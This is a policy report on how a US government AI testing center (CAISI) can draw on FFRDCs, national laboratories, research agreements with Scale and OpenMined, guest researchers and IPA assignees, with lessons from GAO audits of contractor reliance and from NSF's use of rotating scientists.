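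That kind of work requires unusual access. The FAR allows an FFRDC more access than a contractor normally has to sensitive government information, other companies' proprietary data, and government staff and facilities. In AI evaluation, an FFRDC team could compare test logs from rival developers and read classified reports on how attackers use those developers' models.

In return, the operator must run the center in the public interest, keep it independent and free from organisational conflicts of interest, and fully disclose its affairs to the sponsor. The operator may not use its privileged access to compete with private companies, and the center generally may not bid against them for federal work. A company that sells AI products would find these terms hard to accept. The terms also give developers a reason to trust the center with an unreleased model, since it has no competing product.

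An agency that wants a new FFRDC must first show that existing sources cannot meet its need, and must announce its plans publicly. Using an existing center is much faster, because the sponsor can assign work under an agreement that lasts up to five years and can be renewed after a review. Other agencies can also use the center with the sponsor's consent.

NIST already sponsors the National Cybersecurity FFRDC, which MITRE operates. CAISI could probably have it test AI models' hacking ability. Chemical and biological tests would fit less easily, because each FFRDC must stay within the purpose set by its sponsor. Capacity is also limited, since Congress caps the technical staff time that the Defense Department can buy from its FFRDCs each year.

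### The Energy Department's laboratories

Sixteen of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories are FFRDCs. Universities, companies and nonprofits operate them under contract, so most of their scientists are not federal employees. The department runs the other laboratory, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, with its own staff.

The national laboratories have supercomputers, secure buildings and many people with clearances. They are hardest to replace in nuclear evaluations. To judge whether a model has given useful advice on building a weapon, the tester has to know the correct answer, which may be classified. The weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia can keep a bank of classified answers for testing, which an AI company cannot lawfully do.

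CAISSI has worked with the laboratories since it was called the AI Safety Institute. In November 2024, under that name, it set up the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of agencies that tests AI models for national security risks. The first members included the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories.

CAISI can also pay a national laboratory for a particular project through an agreement between the Commerce and Energy Departments. If the laboratory already has the right staff and clearances, this avoids a new competition among vendors. But the Energy Department's own projects come first, and CAISI has to cover the laboratory's costs.

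The laboratories also have ties to the companies whose models they might test. In July 2024 OpenAI and Los Alamos announced a joint study of how AI models could help people with laboratory biology. Such projects give scientists practical experience with new models but also give a laboratory a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

### Cooperative research agreements

CAISI has worked with Scale and OpenMined under a different arrangement, the *cooperative research and development agreement*, or CRADA. Under federal technology-transfer law, a CRADA lets a government laboratory and an outside partner pool staff, equipment, data and inventions for joint research. The partner may also give the laboratory money, but the laboratory may not fund the partner.

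This is attractive to an office with CAISI's budget. The partner gains access to government experts, may obtain rights to resulting inventions, and can publicise its link to a federal center. The law also allows the parties to keep some results confidential for up to five years, which helps when a benchmark depends on secret questions.

An agency has less control under a CRADA than a paying customer would. It cannot order a result by a fixed date, and the partner has to see some benefit in the project. CRADAs also suit research better than urgent testing. Scale and the center released their first benchmark 20 months after announcing their agreement in February 2025.

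### DualChem, the benchmark from Scale AI

Scale is a San Francisco company that supplies data and software to AI developers, businesses and governments. In February 2025 FedScoop reported that the AI Safety Institute had chosen Scale as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on the institute's behalf.

DualChem, released on 28 October 2026, tests how models handle chemistry questions that could serve either legitimate research or harm. Its 600 questions cover topics such as designing, making and purifying molecules. Chemistry experts, most with advanced degrees, wrote the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked them, according to *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026). CAISSI and other government specialists advised on its scope and question categories. The government also chose chemistry as the subject, Scale's policy chief Max Fenkell told FedScoop.

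Scale ran more than 30 leading models on the benchmark. On average they answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Many models identified a question as potentially dangerous but still gave a substantive answer. The models' ratings of how dangerous a question was agreed only weakly with experts' ratings.

Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, whose scores rose from about 32% to about 48% with a model's help. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research, told FedScoop the aim was to measure how much a novice could gain. But chemistry graduates are not novices in the ordinary sense, and answering questions is easier than making a substance in a laboratory. The result shows that models can help people with relevant training, but it does not measure how much closer an untrained person would get to a weapon.

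Neither Scale nor FedScoop says who paid for DualChem. The work came from a CRADA, under which CAISI could not have paid Scale, so Scale most likely covered its own costs. The government would have contributed its specialists' time.

Fenkell told FedScoop that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions, while Scale could build similar tests in any field officials care about. Sehwag's account includes scores but no threshold for judging a model too dangerous to release.

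Scale AI's role seems to have grown since 2025. When the partnership began, the company said it would enable the government to create benchmarks while independent organisations did the testing. By May 2026, Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) described the company as building the benchmarks and running the tests, while the government supplied subject expertise and interpreted the results. If the center's staff only interpret Scale's results, they may lose the ability to design a different test or notice a flaw in Scale's.

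The original plan also let a developer have Scale AI test its model and then decide whether to share the results with the government, so a developer could keep an alarming result private. In its 2026 proposal, Scale AI criticises developers' control over what the government learns and wants outside evaluators to report directly to the government. Scale AI sells evaluations, so it would gain from that change, though this does not make the criticism wrong.

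### Meta's stake in Scale

When Scale became the center's partner, no AI developer owned a large part of it. In June 2025, Meta, which develops its own AI models, invested $14.3 billion in Scale for a 49% nonvoting stake. The deal valued Scale at $29 billion, still its latest confirmed valuation in December 2026, according to *Meta-backed Scale AI hires former Spotify CFO Paul Vogel* (Estrada, 2026).

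Meta has no voting rights in Scale, so it cannot control the company through shareholder votes. But Scale's co-founder and chair, Alexandr Wang, is also Meta's chief AI officer, and Meta is one of Scale's customers.

The Department of War is also a customer, and Estrada reports that Scale helps clients train and improve AI as well as test it. Scale, which keeps DualChem's questions secret, therefore also works for developers whose models may be tested on them. Fenkell stressed to FedScoop that models must never have been exposed to the questions, because they learn to do well on widely available tests. Scale would need to keep its testing staff and data strictly separate from its training business.

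These facts give Meta's rivals a reason to hesitate before handing Scale an unreleased model, and they give CAISI a reason to rerun some of the tests and check the questions itself. They do not show that Meta influenced DualChem. The FAR's conflict rules for contractors do not automatically cover the partnership, because a CRADA is not a purchase. Any conflict-of-interest safeguards would have to come from the agreement or from NIST's own policies.

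### OpenMined and confidential testing

The OpenMined agreement addresses a practical obstacle to outside testing. A developer may refuse to hand over a model, while the evaluator does not want to reveal secret test questions. OpenMined, a nonprofit, makes open-source software for such situations. Collins (2026) explains in *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* that its PySyft tool lets researchers analyse private data without seeing it or receiving a copy.

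NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced the agreement in March 2026. CAISI and OpenMined are studying how to run rigorous tests when the model, the data or the benchmark must stay confidential. NIST expects the findings to inform voluntary standards, including ways to measure AI's effect on workers' productivity.

If the methods work, more outsiders could take part in evaluations without receiving a company's secrets. Evaluators would still need the test logs as well as the score.

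### Guest researchers at NIST

NIST also hosts guest researchers who remain employed elsewhere. A guest might spend several months working with CAISI's staff on a problem of shared interest, such as how to estimate the uncertainty in a benchmark score. The home institution usually keeps paying the guest's salary. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, published in December 2025, offered federal jobs, guest researcher arrangements and nonprofit collaborations, but gave no terms or timetable for the last two.

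The arrangement suits academics who want to work with the center without leaving their university. It may also be open to some people the center cannot hire. The center's citizenship rule applies to its employees, and NIST has long hosted foreign scientists, though it can turn them away on security grounds.

Federal law generally bars agencies from accepting unpaid volunteer work, so a guest researcher's visit needs a genuine research purpose and a proper agreement. Guests have no authority to act for the government, and NIST would have to check that its agreements with developers allowed guests to see confidential test data. For example, a visiting statistician could use public models to develop a better scoring method, but federal staff might have to apply it to an unreleased model.

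## What GAO found when agencies depended on contractors

GAO has warned since 1981 that agencies can lose control of work they give to contractors. Its main audits on the subject predate the government's AI testing center, so they cover other work, such as planning weapons tests, drafting policy and analysing intelligence. GAO repeatedly found that officials had not asked whether contractors were shaping the government's decisions.

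### Five audits, 1991 to 2020

GAO (1991) reviewed contracts at the Energy and Transportation departments and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) because a senator was worried that consultants were doing the government's basic work. GAO later examined the Department of Homeland Security in *Department Of Homeland Security* (2007), the Defense Department in *Defense Acquisitions* (2009), five civilian agencies in *Managing Service Contracts* (2011), and Homeland Security again in *DHS Service Contracts* (2020).

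In most of these audits, GAO read many contract documents and then studied a few contracts closely, interviewing the officials responsible. A statement of work describes what the contractor must do.

| Audit | What GAO examined | How GAO chose it | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991, three agencies | 108 contracts | At random | Parts of 28 contracts may have given contractors government functions or raised other concerns |
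| 2007, Homeland Security | 117 statements of work, nine contracts or orders in detail | By judgment | In none of the nine did officials assess the risk that contractors would influence decisions |
| 2009, Defense | 64 task orders from seven large acquisitions | Acquisitions by judgment, orders at random | More than 75% of the orders closely supported government functions, with no evidence that officials considered the risk |
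| 2011, five civilian agencies | 230 statements of work, 12 contracts or orders in detail | By judgment | At least 120 requested work that closely supported government functions, and few officials considered the risk |
| 2020, Homeland Security | 100 contracts, eight in detail | 75 from service types of special concern, 25 at random | Officials on six of the eight named no specific safeguards |

The audits measured different things, so the table does not show whether supervision improved over time. GAO calculated that Homeland Security's spending on services that need closer attention grew from about $6 billion in fiscal 2013 to $9.5 billion in fiscal 2018, in 2018 dollars. The $9.5 billion was 65% of the department's spending on service contracts that year. It includes closely associated and critical functions, along with other service types that the department flags with OMB's approval.

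The Defense Department's spending on professional and management support nearly tripled between 2001 and 2008, to $42 billion, according to GAO. Over the same years, the workforce that buys and manages the department's goods and services shrank by 2.6%.

### How agencies lose control

An agency can lose control when a contractor drafts a policy, too few officials know enough to challenge the draft, and no record shows who made the important choices.

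An EPA management contract worth about $9 million called for a firm to write the criteria that the agency would use to decide which of its work was inherently governmental. GAO saw a possible conflict of interest, because the firm could later have competed for work that its criteria opened to contractors. EPA officials conceded that their own staff should probably have written the criteria, and said they did not have enough capable staff to supervise the contract.

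The Energy Department relied on a consultant in disputes over electricity prices. He testified for the government before New Mexico's utility regulator and proposed further work orders for himself in the case. The official who monitored him had several years less experience and was close to retirement. That official was the only person at the agency who knew the field, though he was training others.

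Vague contracts make this kind of growth hard to see. GAO found that phrases such as "to assist" and "to support" did not show how much of the work the contractor would do. Sixteen years later, it found that six of the nine Homeland Security contracts it studied lacked detail or covered a wide mix of services.

The second step, checking the draft, depends partly on how many officials there are to do it. One Homeland Security official had to oversee a $42.4 million order with 58 tasks, ranging from intelligence analysis to budget planning, for more than 15 offices. Officials told GAO this was probably not enough oversight.

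Officials also need to understand the work they contract out. The Coast Guard hired a contractor to run computer simulations of its future fleet. Officials expected one change to a simulation to take about four hours, but the contractor estimated 120 hours. The officials admitted to GAO that they lacked the expertise to work out what the task required.

At the Transportation Department's Office of Airline Information, contractors had developed certain computer functions and, for several years, had been the only people running them. A senior official worried that federal staff did not know enough to oversee the work, but budget limits and competing priorities had delayed hiring. GAO also studied two offices that coordinate federal research on nanotechnology and information technology. Each had only one or two federal employees, and contractors did most of the work.

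An agency that cannot judge a contractor's work may rely on weak measures of quality. GAO reported that Defense Department staff often measured quality by the number of complaints about a contractor. That measure would miss a flawed analysis if nobody in the office could recognise the flaw.

GAO found gaps in agencies' records on their use of contractors. Homeland Security used a questionnaire to estimate how many federal employees each contract needed. For 25 of 75 contracts in the categories of special concern, the department could not produce the questionnaire or the completed form lacked the information behind the estimate. In 2014, GAO reported that 40% of the 287 contractor records it reviewed at eight civilian intelligence agencies contained no evidence for the agency's stated reason for using contractors.

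Contractors also become harder to replace the longer they stay. All nine of the Homeland Security contracts that GAO studied in 2007 lasted more than a year. In five, the department kept using contractors without reconsidering, even though the original reason for hiring them, such as the need to open an office quickly, no longer applied. Its purchasing office once set up a stopgap order for budget, policy and intelligence support without competition, then modified the order 20 times and extended it for almost 18 months. When the office opened the work to competition, the same contractor won all six new contracts.

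### A weapons-testing report, from draft to Congress

The closest parallel to AI evaluation in these audits is the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which assesses how the military tests new weapons. In 1991 the office had fewer than 50 employees and bought all its analytical support from one nonprofit organisation.

The nonprofit charged about $400,000 to design a way to test aircraft competing for the close air support mission, which means attacking enemy forces near friendly troops. Normally, a Pentagon official called an action officer would follow the analysis and approve its methods. The officer would then write a separate report based on the contractor's report and other sources, and colleagues would comment on it before the office took a position.

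In March 1989 the office sent Congress a report that was virtually identical to the contractor's, from organisation to conclusions. The only material difference was an added executive summary. Officials told GAO that they had worked so closely with the contractor that its report was a joint product. The report to Congress credited several Defense Department offices but never mentioned the contractor, an omission GAO called misleading.

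The office later found documents showing that its staff had taken an active part in the work, so officials may well have controlled the result. But GAO could not tell from the first set of records whether the report was a joint one or a contractor's report issued under the government's name.

GAO had chosen this task order and six others at random from a list of 44. The office produced a report that differed materially from the contractor's in only one of the seven. That report was on an anti-aircraft gun and raised concerns the contractor had not covered. The Defense Department objected that missing paperwork did not show that contractors were doing the government's job. GAO did not claim that it did, and reached no conclusion about whether the working relationship was proper.

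### Why agencies hired contractors

Agencies often had good reasons to use contractors. After the attacks of September 2001, the new Transportation Security Administration needed an office to handle employee relations for 60,000 newly hired airport screeners. Its officials told GAO that staffing it with qualified federal employees would have taken several years. Homeland Security's headquarters had two people managing human resources for about 800 employees, and officials expected hiring and training enough staff to take three to five years.

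GAO asked 48 officials about the headquarters contracts it questioned in 1991. Twenty-six said their agency had too few staff for the work, and 19 said it lacked the expertise. GAO said contracting was essential because the government cannot employ enough people with every skill it might need.

Contractors also suit temporary work. GAO reported that the Department of Housing and Urban Development hired contractors to help its purchasing office through a short-term staff shortage, then ended the arrangement when it received money for more federal employees.

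Agencies used some contracts more because of budget rules than because of the work itself. Limits on the number of federal positions may have influenced 26 of the 28 contracts that GAO questioned in 1991. EPA budget officials said it was much easier to get OMB's approval for contract money than for new jobs. Twenty years later, a senior Federal Transit Administration official told GAO that the agency had about $77 million for oversight contracts but could not use it to hire federal employees for the same purpose.

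Using contractors did not necessarily save money. In a separate review of 12 Energy Department support contracts, GAO estimated that 11 cost about 25% more than using federal employees. Agencies often did not know which option was cheaper. Contracting for AI specialists is also unlikely to save money, because they earn much more in private industry, but it may still be the quickest way to get their work.

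### What agencies did with GAO's advice

Agencies usually agreed that contractors could gain too much influence, but they resisted some of GAO's remedies. In 1991 OMB agreed that it should clarify the rules but rejected GAO's proposals that each agency write its own list of reserved work and that Congress and OMB consider lifting the limits on civilian positions. The Defense Department accepted every recommendation in the 2009 audit.

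Homeland Security fully accepted three of the five recommendations in the 2007 audit and partly accepted the other two. It argued that its planning guide already covered risk. GAO replied that the guide addressed matters such as cost and schedule but not contractors' influence on decisions.

According to GAO, the Department of Homeland Security then began requiring senior purchasing officials to review professional service contracts worth more than $1 million, and in 2010 it sent its agencies a strategy for balancing federal and contract staff. When GAO compared five civilian agencies in 2011, only Homeland Security had a process for identifying the risks of contracts that closely support government functions.

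The Department of Homeland Security lost some of that progress in March 2019, when it dropped the questionnaire it had used to plan federal oversight. Officials told GAO that staff no longer needed such detailed questions and that the software was becoming obsolete. The replacement form had no question about how many federal employees a contract would need. Of the nine completed forms GAO examined for work closely associated with inherently governmental functions, none included an estimate of that number and only two described any safeguards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, one of the department's agencies, created its own form so it could keep calculating the number.

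Homeland Security rejected four of the six recommendations in the 2020 audit. It argued that officials already had to certify that they had enough staff, and that its budget documents already contained enough information about contracts. GAO had recorded these results by August 2024:

- The department had carried out two recommendations. Its form now flags service types of special concern and gives examples of safeguards, and officials must record which safeguards they will use.
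- Three recommendations remained open. They called for earlier review of risky service requirements, guidance on how many federal employees a contract needs, and clearer budget information for Congress.
- GAO closed the sixth as not implemented. It had asked the department to document why it waived certain contract reviews, but the department abolished the review procedure in 2022.

In 2011 GAO asked OMB to set a deadline for agencies to write procedures for managing the risks of these contracts. OMB agreed, but GAO reported in 2020 that OMB had never set one.

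In 2019 GAO also found that the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, did not require contracting officers to document how they would oversee contractors doing work closely associated with inherently governmental functions. The agency generally agreed to fix this.

### How much the audits prove

The audits cannot show how common these problems are across the government. GAO chose most of its cases because they looked risky or involved a lot of money. The 2009 audit selected task orders at random, but only from seven acquisitions GAO had already picked. The 1991 audit came closest to a fair sample of the three agencies' contracts, but GAO still warned against generalising from it. GAO raised no concern about 80 of the 108 contracts in that audit, and usually questioned only particular tasks in the other 28.

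The evidence of weak supervision is stronger than the evidence of harm. GAO did not try to trace the effects of the contracts it questioned in 1991, partly because many were still running. Instead, it cited investigations of other programmes to show what could go wrong. In one of these, the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, found in 1987 that the Energy Department relied almost entirely on contractors to identify safety problems at its weapons reactors.

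GAO also cited the Hubble Space Telescope, which went into orbit with a flawed mirror. The contractor had told NASA it would rely entirely on one test instrument and would not test the optics again later in assembly. NASA accepted the plan and did not follow the work closely enough to discover the problem.

GAO cautioned that the use of contractors did not necessarily cause these failures. Hubble's contractor was building equipment rather than advising officials. The audits also did not compare contractors' advice with what federal employees would have produced, so they cannot show that agencies would have made better decisions with their own staff. They do show, across several agencies and nearly 30 years, that officials often failed to consider how much influence a contractor had, and that this influence often could not be determined from their records.

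### Which findings apply to AI testing

Of the problems GAO found, the lack of technical knowledge applies most directly to AI evaluation. If Coast Guard officials could not tell how much work a simulation needed, an official without AI expertise is unlikely to know whether a contractor tried hard enough to draw out a model's dangerous abilities. Because its staff is small, CAISI could also become as dependent on one outside group as the Pentagon's testing office was.

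Protecting confidential information is another shared problem. In the 2020 audit, officials overseeing technical support for nuclear detection mainly checked whether the contractor had finished its tasks and how much money remained. GAO noted that they named no extra steps to address the contractor's possible access to confidential business information. If a contractor evaluated an unreleased AI model, checking only that the final report arrived on time would leave the developer's confidential information unprotected.

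In the same audit, GAO found that contractors helped US Citizenship and Immigration Services answer requests for government records, but the software let only users with federal employee credentials approve a response. The NSA could easily use a similar control to stop a contractor from designating a covered frontier model, though officials could still approve the contractor's advice without scrutinizing it.

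Other GAO findings may not apply to CAISI. Homeland Security spends billions of dollars on service contracts, while CAISI has little money for them, so one CAISI official is unlikely to have to supervise 58 unrelated tasks. AI tests can also be easier to check than a policy paper, because a second team with the model, the questions and the logs can repeat part of a test. Some results will still vary between runs, and the developer may withdraw access to the model after the test.

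Pre-release AI tests also differ in timing from the contracts GAO audited. Many of those contracts ran for years, long enough for contractors to become indispensable but also for officials to notice. Homeland Security could add a second supervisor when it replaced a contract, but a pre-release AI test would probably be over before CAISI could add one.

CAISSI's partnership with Scale also falls outside the system GAO audited. Because it is not a purchase, no contracting officer has to check it for inherently governmental work or assign someone to monitor Scale's performance. If CAISSI wants a record of which benchmark design choices Scale made and which CAISSI staff made, it has to require one in the agreement or keep the record itself.

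## Borrowing staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act

Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970, a federal agency can borrow a specialist from a university, nonprofit or research center for up to four years. The specialist, called an assignee, works inside the agency and then returns to their old job. Agency officials direct the assignee's daily work, which they may not do under an ordinary service contract.

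### Which organisations can lend staff

Congress passed the act so that federal, state and local governments could share staff. The act, which appears in the U.S. Code under *Government Organization and Employees*, also covers universities and a category of "other organizations". That category includes FFRDCs, which Congress added in 1994, and nonprofits, but only if one of their principal functions is to offer advice, research, education or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management.

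For-profit companies fit none of these categories. This includes public benefit corporations such as Anthropic, whose charters commit them to a public purpose but which cannot produce the IRS statement of nonprofit status that the regulations require. OpenAI has both nonprofit and for-profit parts, and LawAI considers its eligibility unclear because it could depend on which part employs the person. LawAI has proposed opening the act to companies, with safeguards.

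Nonprofit evaluators have a better chance of qualifying, and LawAI thinks METR and Redwood Research are likely to. But nonprofit status alone is not enough. METR, which also works with AI companies, would have to show that serving governments or universities is one of its principal functions.

The borrowing agency decides whether to certify a nonprofit as eligible. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)*, the nonprofit submits its articles of incorporation, bylaws, tax statement and any other evidence of what it does. If the agency refuses, the nonprofit can ask the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) to reconsider. Universities and officially listed federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) do not need this certification.

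According to OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, a certification is permanent and other agencies may rely on it. But LawAI notes that a nonprofit cannot get one until it has a candidate for an assignment, so its first assignment is likely to take the longest to arrange.

### The 90-day rule

The assignee must have worked for the lending organization for at least 90 days in a career position. OPM excludes students who work as research or teaching assistants or in similar temporary jobs. Agencies therefore cannot use the IPA to borrow doctoral students, nor can they use it to borrow independent researchers, who have no employer to lend them.

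The rule also makes it harder for a company engineer to qualify by taking a nominal university post. A similar arrangement occurred at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research and borrows many scientists as staff. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NSF's Vetting Process* (2023) examined 25 of the 150 assignments that began in 2018 and 2019 and found one ineligible executive. The executive's employer had not joined the Act's programme, so an institution that had joined provided an unpaid research post that began and ended on the same days as the NSF assignment.

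The second institution told NSF that it had created the post to make the assignment possible. But one of its senior officials certified that it paid the executive $250,000 a year, the salary NSF had negotiated. Federal prosecutors declined the case. NSF had relied on the institutions lending staff to confirm employment and pay, and the inspector general advised it to ask for documents.

### The agreement and the salary

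The agency, the lender and the assignee must sign a written agreement before work begins. It sets out the duties, the supervision, the salary, the share each side will pay and the assignee's right to return. OPM does not have to approve the agreement, but LawAI reports that the process takes three to six months on average and sometimes a year, partly because lawyers on both sides have to review the terms.

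An agency can avoid some of that delay by signing agreements early. Assignments can be part-time or intermittent, so the center could complete the paperwork and security checks for a university biologist now and call on that person when a developer offers a new model. However, the university can still refuse to release the biologist at that point. One academic told LawAI that universities can be reluctant to release staff even with plenty of notice.

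The agency may pay all, some or none of the cost. OPM advises that whichever side benefits more should pay more, but the parties can negotiate. The agency can also pay moving expenses, which an assignee who leaves early may have to repay.

### Appointed and detailed assignees

The agency can either *appoint* an assignee to a temporary federal job without the usual competition or take the person on *detail*, in which case they remain the lender's employee. Under the U.S. Code and OPM's guidance, the two arrangements differ in status and pay but have the same limits on supervision.

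| | Appointed | Detailed |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | The agency, for nearly all purposes | The lender, though many federal laws apply, including those on ethics and confidentiality |
| Salary | The agency pays on a federal scale | The lender pays, and the agency may reimburse it |
| Pay above the federal maximum | No | Possible |
| Leading a project and assigning work | Yes | Yes |
| Rating, disciplining or rewarding federal employees | No | No |

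A detail suits well-paid academics. A computer scientist who earns $250,000 at a university could keep that salary while working at the center, even though it is well above the top of the center's advertised range. If a detailee's home salary is lower than the federal rate for the job, the agency makes up the difference.

An appointment may be legally safer than a detail if the center wants the assignee to make government decisions, such as whether a model crosses an official danger threshold. The ban on contracting out inherently governmental functions does not cover IPA agreements, but a federal employee must still perform those functions. Detailees count as federal employees under certain laws, but the FAIR Act is not one of them.

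The limit on supervision is recent. In 2008, OPM's guidance, *Assignment of a Non-federal Employee to a Federal Agency*, allowed assignees to supervise federal employees. GAO warned in January 2022 that the guidance was unclear, and OPM rewrote it that July to bar such supervision, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Review of NSF's Use of Non-Federal Employees in Supervisory Positions* (2025). OPM reasoned that the practice would violate federal law and create a serious conflict of interest. A borrowed scientist could therefore run the center's tests of a new model and set the team's deadlines, but a federal manager would have to write the team's performance reviews.

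### How an assignment ends

An assignment lasts up to two years, and the agency can extend it for up to two more if all parties agree. After four continuous years, the assignee must return to the lending organization for at least 12 months before another assignment.

Either the agency or the lender can end the arrangement at any time, with 30 days' notice where possible. It also ends automatically if the assignee stops working for the lender. If a professor on loan to the center resigned from the university to join an AI company, for example, the professor would also lose the federal post.

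The agreement should let assignees return to their old job or a comparable one. OPM tells agencies not to offer assignees permanent posts, because the programme is not meant for changing careers. The center would lose an assignee's experience after four years at most, unless its permanent staff had learned from them.

### How a foundation can pay

The lender can use outside money to pay the assignee. LawAI describes an arrangement in which a foundation gives a grant to a university or nonprofit, which uses it to pay the assignee's salary while the agency pays little or nothing. The foundation generally cannot give the money to the agency, because agencies need statutory authority to accept gifts. Paying the assignee directly would also be risky, because criminal law restricts outside pay for government work.

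This could help an office with the center's budget, but the agreement might not show who was paying. OPM's list of what an agreement should contain includes how the agency and lender split the costs, but not where the lender's money comes from, so an agency that wants to know about a foundation's role has to ask.

A nonprofit that recruits fellows to place them in government also has to satisfy the 90-day rule. It must employ them in genuine career positions, and the loan must benefit both the nonprofit and the agency.

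### The dispute over Horizon and RAND

The best-known dispute about privately funded AI staff concerns the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Horizon's fellows were working on AI policy with money from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its funds from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

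Critics pointed to the funder's ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, had sat on OpenAI's board and was married to Anthropic's president. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Critics also objected to the funder's focus on catastrophic risks from AI. They feared that fellows who shared it would shift attention from present harms, such as discrimination, to licensing rules that large developers could afford more easily than their rivals. A funder could have this effect without instructing any fellow, by deciding which kinds of expert an office can have for free.

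Horizon replied that it does not promote particular policies and that the host offices direct its fellows' work. Its defenders see the programme as a normal response to a real shortage of technical staff. Scientific societies have paid for fellows in Congress since the 1970s, and an office with no technical staff may have to rely on company lobbyists. Concern about catastrophic risk is also common among AI researchers, so a fellow who shares it did not necessarily get it from a funder.

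RAND faced similar criticism. Politico reported in December 2023 that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year, and that RAND's staff had helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had also been a trustee of the body that helps choose Anthropic's board. RAND responded that officials had asked for its expertise and that its funders do not control its findings.

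The two cases involve different kinds of influence, because RAND mainly supplied analysis that officials could compare with other advice, while Horizon supplied people who worked in the offices. The IPA covers at most some of Horizon's placements, because its list of eligible agencies does not name the offices of members of Congress. Politico documented the money and the access, which are good reasons for disclosure but do not prove that a funder dictated any decision.

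### What borrowed scientists cost NSF

NSF has the best-documented record of heavy IPA use. It calls its borrowed scientists *rotators*, and nearly all of those who come under the IPA are detailees. Many serve as program directors, who choose outside reviewers for research proposals and recommend which proposals to fund. NSF values their up-to-date knowledge and their links with researchers.

GAO's *National Science Foundation* (2018) counted between 162 and 190 IPA rotators a year at NSF from 2008 to 2017. They accounted for about 12% of the workforce but 17% of staff costs. In fiscal 2017 they cost $39.1 million, or about $241,000 each, including travel and benefits. Of the 162 rotators that year, 63 earned more than $187,000, the top salary for senior federal executives. The highest-paid earned about $311,000. More than half of the 63 worked in computing or engineering, where NSF had trouble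 matching outside pay.

NSF's inspector general had calculated that rotators cost $6.7 million more in fiscal 2012 than permanent employees would have. NSF responded with three changes for new agreements from fiscal 2017:

- Lenders had to pay at least 10% of salary and benefits, unless NSF granted a waiver.
- Rotators could take no more than 12 paid trips a year to their home institutions.
- NSF stopped paying rotators up to $10,000 a year for lost consulting income.

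The first change met little resistance. Institutions paid the full 10% or more for 54 of the 55 rotators it covered that year. One rotator worried that smaller universities might not be able to afford it.

NSF's *IPA Rotator Study* (2022) later took a more favourable view of the cost, though NSF was judging its own programme. According to GAO, the study concluded that the programme appeared to help the agency meet its goals for less than it would otherwise have to spend. The inspector general had compared rotators with permanent employees in similar jobs, but NSF may not have been able to hire equally good scientists at federal salaries.

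GAO's interviews with NSF staff suggest that borrowed staff work better when paired with a permanent employee, though the interviews were too few to represent the whole agency. NSF often paired rotators this way, and both rotators and permanent employees praised the practice. One employee recalled an executive rotator who had no such partner and whose unfamiliarity with NSF caused inefficiency for a year.

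### Conflicts of interest at NSF

Rotators usually come from universities that receive NSF grants, and many have NSF grants of their own. They made up about 30% of program officers in 2015, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Opportunities to Strengthen Controls over Rotator Conflicts of Interest* (2015). The report also criticised the handling of one rotator's conflicts.

NSF already had many safeguards. Rotators had to stop leading their NSF-funded projects before they arrived, disclose their finances every year and stay out of decisions about their home institutions. For a year after leaving, they needed a substitute to negotiate with NSF for them.

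The NSF Office of Inspector General's *NSF Controls to Mitigate IPA Conflicts of Interest* (2017) tested these safeguards across the agency and found several gaps:

- The grants software displayed a warning when a rotator opened a file that posed a conflict, but the rotator could click past it. Auditors asked three rotators to try, and all three got in. One, a division director, could read the confidential reviews of her own proposal.
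- Three rotators applied for new grants while at NSF, despite a rule against it. NSF funded two of the proposals, one of them for $783,506 on the day the rotator's assignment ended. Its lawyers regarded two of the three proposals as continuations of earlier work, which the rules allow.
- Two of 11 grants to recent rotators had no substitute negotiator.
- In 2015, 57 of 233 financial disclosures arrived late. That fell to 11 of 194 in 2016.

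NSF agreed to clarify and enforce its rules, but it refused to change the software, arguing that the risk was too low to justify the cost. The inspector general replied that NSF could instead make sure it never assigned rotators files that posed a conflict, which would not require an expensive new system.

The audit found gaps in the safeguards, but it does not show that rotators steered money to themselves or their universities. Ethics warnings do not always work, however. The NSF Office of Inspector General (2024) reported investigating a program officer who had ignored ethics officials' advice about an award involving her home institution.

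An AI testing center would face a similar problem if it borrowed a researcher whose university laboratory depended on a developer's money. It could remove that developer's test files from the researcher's account, which would be more reliable than an on-screen warning.

### The end of rotators as supervisors

NSF relied on rotators to manage staff as well as judge proposals. In October 2024, more than two years after OPM changed its guidance, rotators held 27 of the agency's 279 supervisory posts. They included six of the eight assistant directors, who led the main scientific directorates, and half of the 36 division directors. Together they directly supervised 197 people.

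NSF had asked OPM about possible solutions, and OPM confirmed in September 2024 that rotators could not be supervisors. NSF still advertised supervisory jobs to them over the next three months. It told the inspector general that the change was complicated because it had a fixed number of senior federal positions and would have to amend existing agreements.

In May 2025 the National Science Foundation's *Workforce Restructuring Actions* (2025) announced that rotators would stop supervising federal employees. NSF would also cut its temporary workforce, which included some federal employees as well as rotators, from 368 people to about 70, and keep temporary staff mainly for the president's priorities, including AI. Zhang's *NSF Elevates Career Staff to Lead Directorates* (2026) reported that by May 2026 permanent employees led the directorates and no rotator supervised federal staff.

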